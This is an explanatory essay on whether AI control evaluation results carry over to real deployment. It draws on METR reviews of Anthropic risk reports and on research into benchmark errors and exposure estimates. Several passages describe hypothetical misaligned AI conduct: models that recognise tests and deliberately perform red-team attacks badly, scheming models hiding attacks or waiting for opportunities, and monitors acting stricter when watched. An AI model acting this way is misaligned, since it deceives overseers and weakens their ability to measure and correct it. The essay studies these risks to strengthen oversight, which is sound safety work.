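Developers can't repeat every test for every small update. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic handled this. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low, and argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A stated scope tells readers when to stop relying on an assessment, but a developer may struggle to tell whether a new model is still within it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation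 that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

The Singapore document recommends that evaluators record the system version, the test environment, the tasks, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what counted as success. They should also state the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. A developer could then compare the test with its own deployment item by item.

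### How much small changes matter

Kirgis and colleagues concluded that trivial changes to a benchmark's setup can easily flip a reported result. They read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what AI agents did during benchmark tests, and compared what they found with published reports from evaluators such as METR and UK AISI.

Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools frequently improved agents' performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on customer service for an airline, had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on a strict measure that requires an agent to succeed on all five attempts at a task.

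These were tests of capability, but the same faults would affect both the safety and usefulness scores in a control evaluation. If a tool doesn't work, the red team's attacks will fail more often and the model will get less ordinary work done. A faulty test environment therefore tends to make a protocol look safer and less useful than it is. When a developer fixes the fault, the usefulness score may rise and the safety score may fall even if the protocol stays the same.

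Computing budgets can have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cybersecurity agents improved by a roughly constant amount each time their budget grew by the same factor. Suppose an attack succeeds 4% of the time on a small budget, and each tenfold increase adds 5 percentage points. With 100 times the budget, it would succeed 14% of the time. The 4% figure would be correct for the small budget, but it wouldn't carry over to a deployment in which the model can use much more compute.

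Logs help because they show why an attack failed. Suppose 12 of 300 attacks succeed, a rate of 4%. If the logs show that 100 attacks failed because of tool crashes rather than the protocol, the success rate among the other 200 is 6%. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. But they collected examples of known problems, so their evidence shows how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

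### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The Singapore document reports that some leading systems have recognised tests in the past year and changed their behaviour in response, and it concludes that this has already undermined some evaluations. It also says nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed evaluations.

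A control evaluation doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour, but the model still has to carry out the red team's attacks. If it recognises the test and deliberately carries them out badly, the measured failure rate will be too low and the protocol will look safer than it is.

Evaluation awareness could also affect the defence. An AI system that reviews outputs as part of the protocol might be stricter when it recognises a test, which would again make the safety score too high. The usefulness score will be too high if the model works harder when it thinks someone is measuring its performance.

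The Singapore document suggests removing cues that reveal a test, making tests harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during them. Evaluators can do some of this by using copies of real work instead of invented tasks. They can't easily confirm that these measures worked, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's August report says evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

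### From a test rate to an exposure estimate

Even a test rate that carries over perfectly doesn't tell a developer how often harm will occur, because that also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a simple conversion for harmful requests to chatbots:

Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. The result estimates the share of all requests that are harmful and that the model answers.

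Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and take the prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The data are useful only as an illustration. The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
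| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

For violence, the calculation is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³. For sexual content, it is (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593, or about 9.0 × 10⁻³. The paper instead gives 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Yu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two prevalences, since doing so produces exactly these numbers. The mistake puts violence at the top of the list instead of sexual content.

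The corrected figures support the paper's argument just as well. The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but exposure to sexual content was about six times as high because users asked for it much more often. A developer who looked only at refusal rates would wrongly conclude that exposure to violent content was higher.

The estimate assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test requests, and that a service's users resemble those in WildChat. It also doesn't account for severity, so 11 answers about self-harm could matter more than 1,500 about violence. Yu and colleagues recommend calling test results "observed frequencies" instead of "probabilities", so that readers don't apply them too broadly.

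### Why nobody knows how often AI systems attack

A developer can't do the same conversion for a control evaluation, because nobody knows how often the AI system attacks, and collecting more data may not reveal it.

Users who ask a chatbot for something harmful usually do so openly, so researchers can count their requests, but a scheming model would try to hide its attacks. Suppose a developer finds no attacks in a million tasks. If it would have noticed every attack, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 per million. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the bound is about 30 per million. The developer doesn't know which detection rate is closer to the truth.

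A scheming model could also wait for a good enough opportunity, so one that has never attacked may still do so. Its past behavior is a weaker guide than the habits of chatbot users, which give some indication of what they will ask next month. The model's attack rate could change suddenly when the developer gives it more access. The rate may also depend on the protocol, because a model that expects the checks to catch it has less reason to try. A developer therefore can't measure the attack rate under a strict protocol and use it for a looser one.

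An average attack rate can be misleading because copies of one model may share the same aims, whereas requests from thousands of separate users tend to average out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is scheming, and a scheming model would attack on one task in 1,000. The average is one attack in 100,000 tasks, but the true rate is either one in 1,000 or zero.

The calculation works better for recklessness. If a careless model doesn't hide what it does, a developer can estimate a rough rate by counting incidents in the logs, at least for the tasks and access the model has had so far.

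### Where a control score fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer describes the risks, states its assumptions and presents evidence for each step. According to the Singapore document, a safety case must cover the system's whole life cycle and all the safety techniques it uses, including how they interact with each other and with the outside world.

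A control score can support the claim that the safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the model attacked. The developer needs separate arguments that the test covered the right harms, that the red team searched well, and that the result carries over to real use.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has much the same structure. It presents eight claims, including those discussed earlier about misalignment and safeguards. The company also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its threat modelling is sufficient, and that the risk from someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

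Anthropic makes separate arguments for its safeguards against reversible and irreversible threats, and for use inside and outside the company, so one control score couldn't support all of them. The score would also depend on the claims about threat modelling and covert capabilities, which affect what harms the evaluators count and how strong an attacker the red team needs to simulate.

Small doubts about external validity can add up. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that each of the five conditions (tasks, outcomes, protocol, people and model version) matches real use. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five match is only 59%. A mismatch wouldn't necessarily make the deployment dangerous, but the developer would have to adjust the score before relying on it. To leave room for such errors, a developer that could accept a 5% failure rate might choose a protocol with a measured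 rate of 1%.

### What METR could check

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during the publication process. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

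Reviewers who have only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and whether its threat model leaves out an important harm, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete. For example, an appendix to Anthropic's report describes how the company monitors its own use of its models and includes a section on tests of the automated monitoring. A reader can judge whether the described results support the claim about safeguards, but would need logs and interviews to find out whether the monitoring ran everywhere it was supposed to or how staff responded to its warnings.

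This makes it hard for an outside reader to assess external validity. They can fairly easily check the outcomes and the model version on paper, but not the protocol as actually run or the people who respond. For example, a reviewer working from a description of the safeguards would have been unlikely to find the eleven-month classifier gap before Anthropic did.

METR has had more information for other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other materials. In November, METR published a review of another section of the August report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, for which it had the private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that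 the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the more specific private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A company could be similarly imprecise about a control score. A failure rate "below 5%" could be 4.9% or 0.5%, but only the second leaves much room for error when the protocol is deployed.

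Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that much of the important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.
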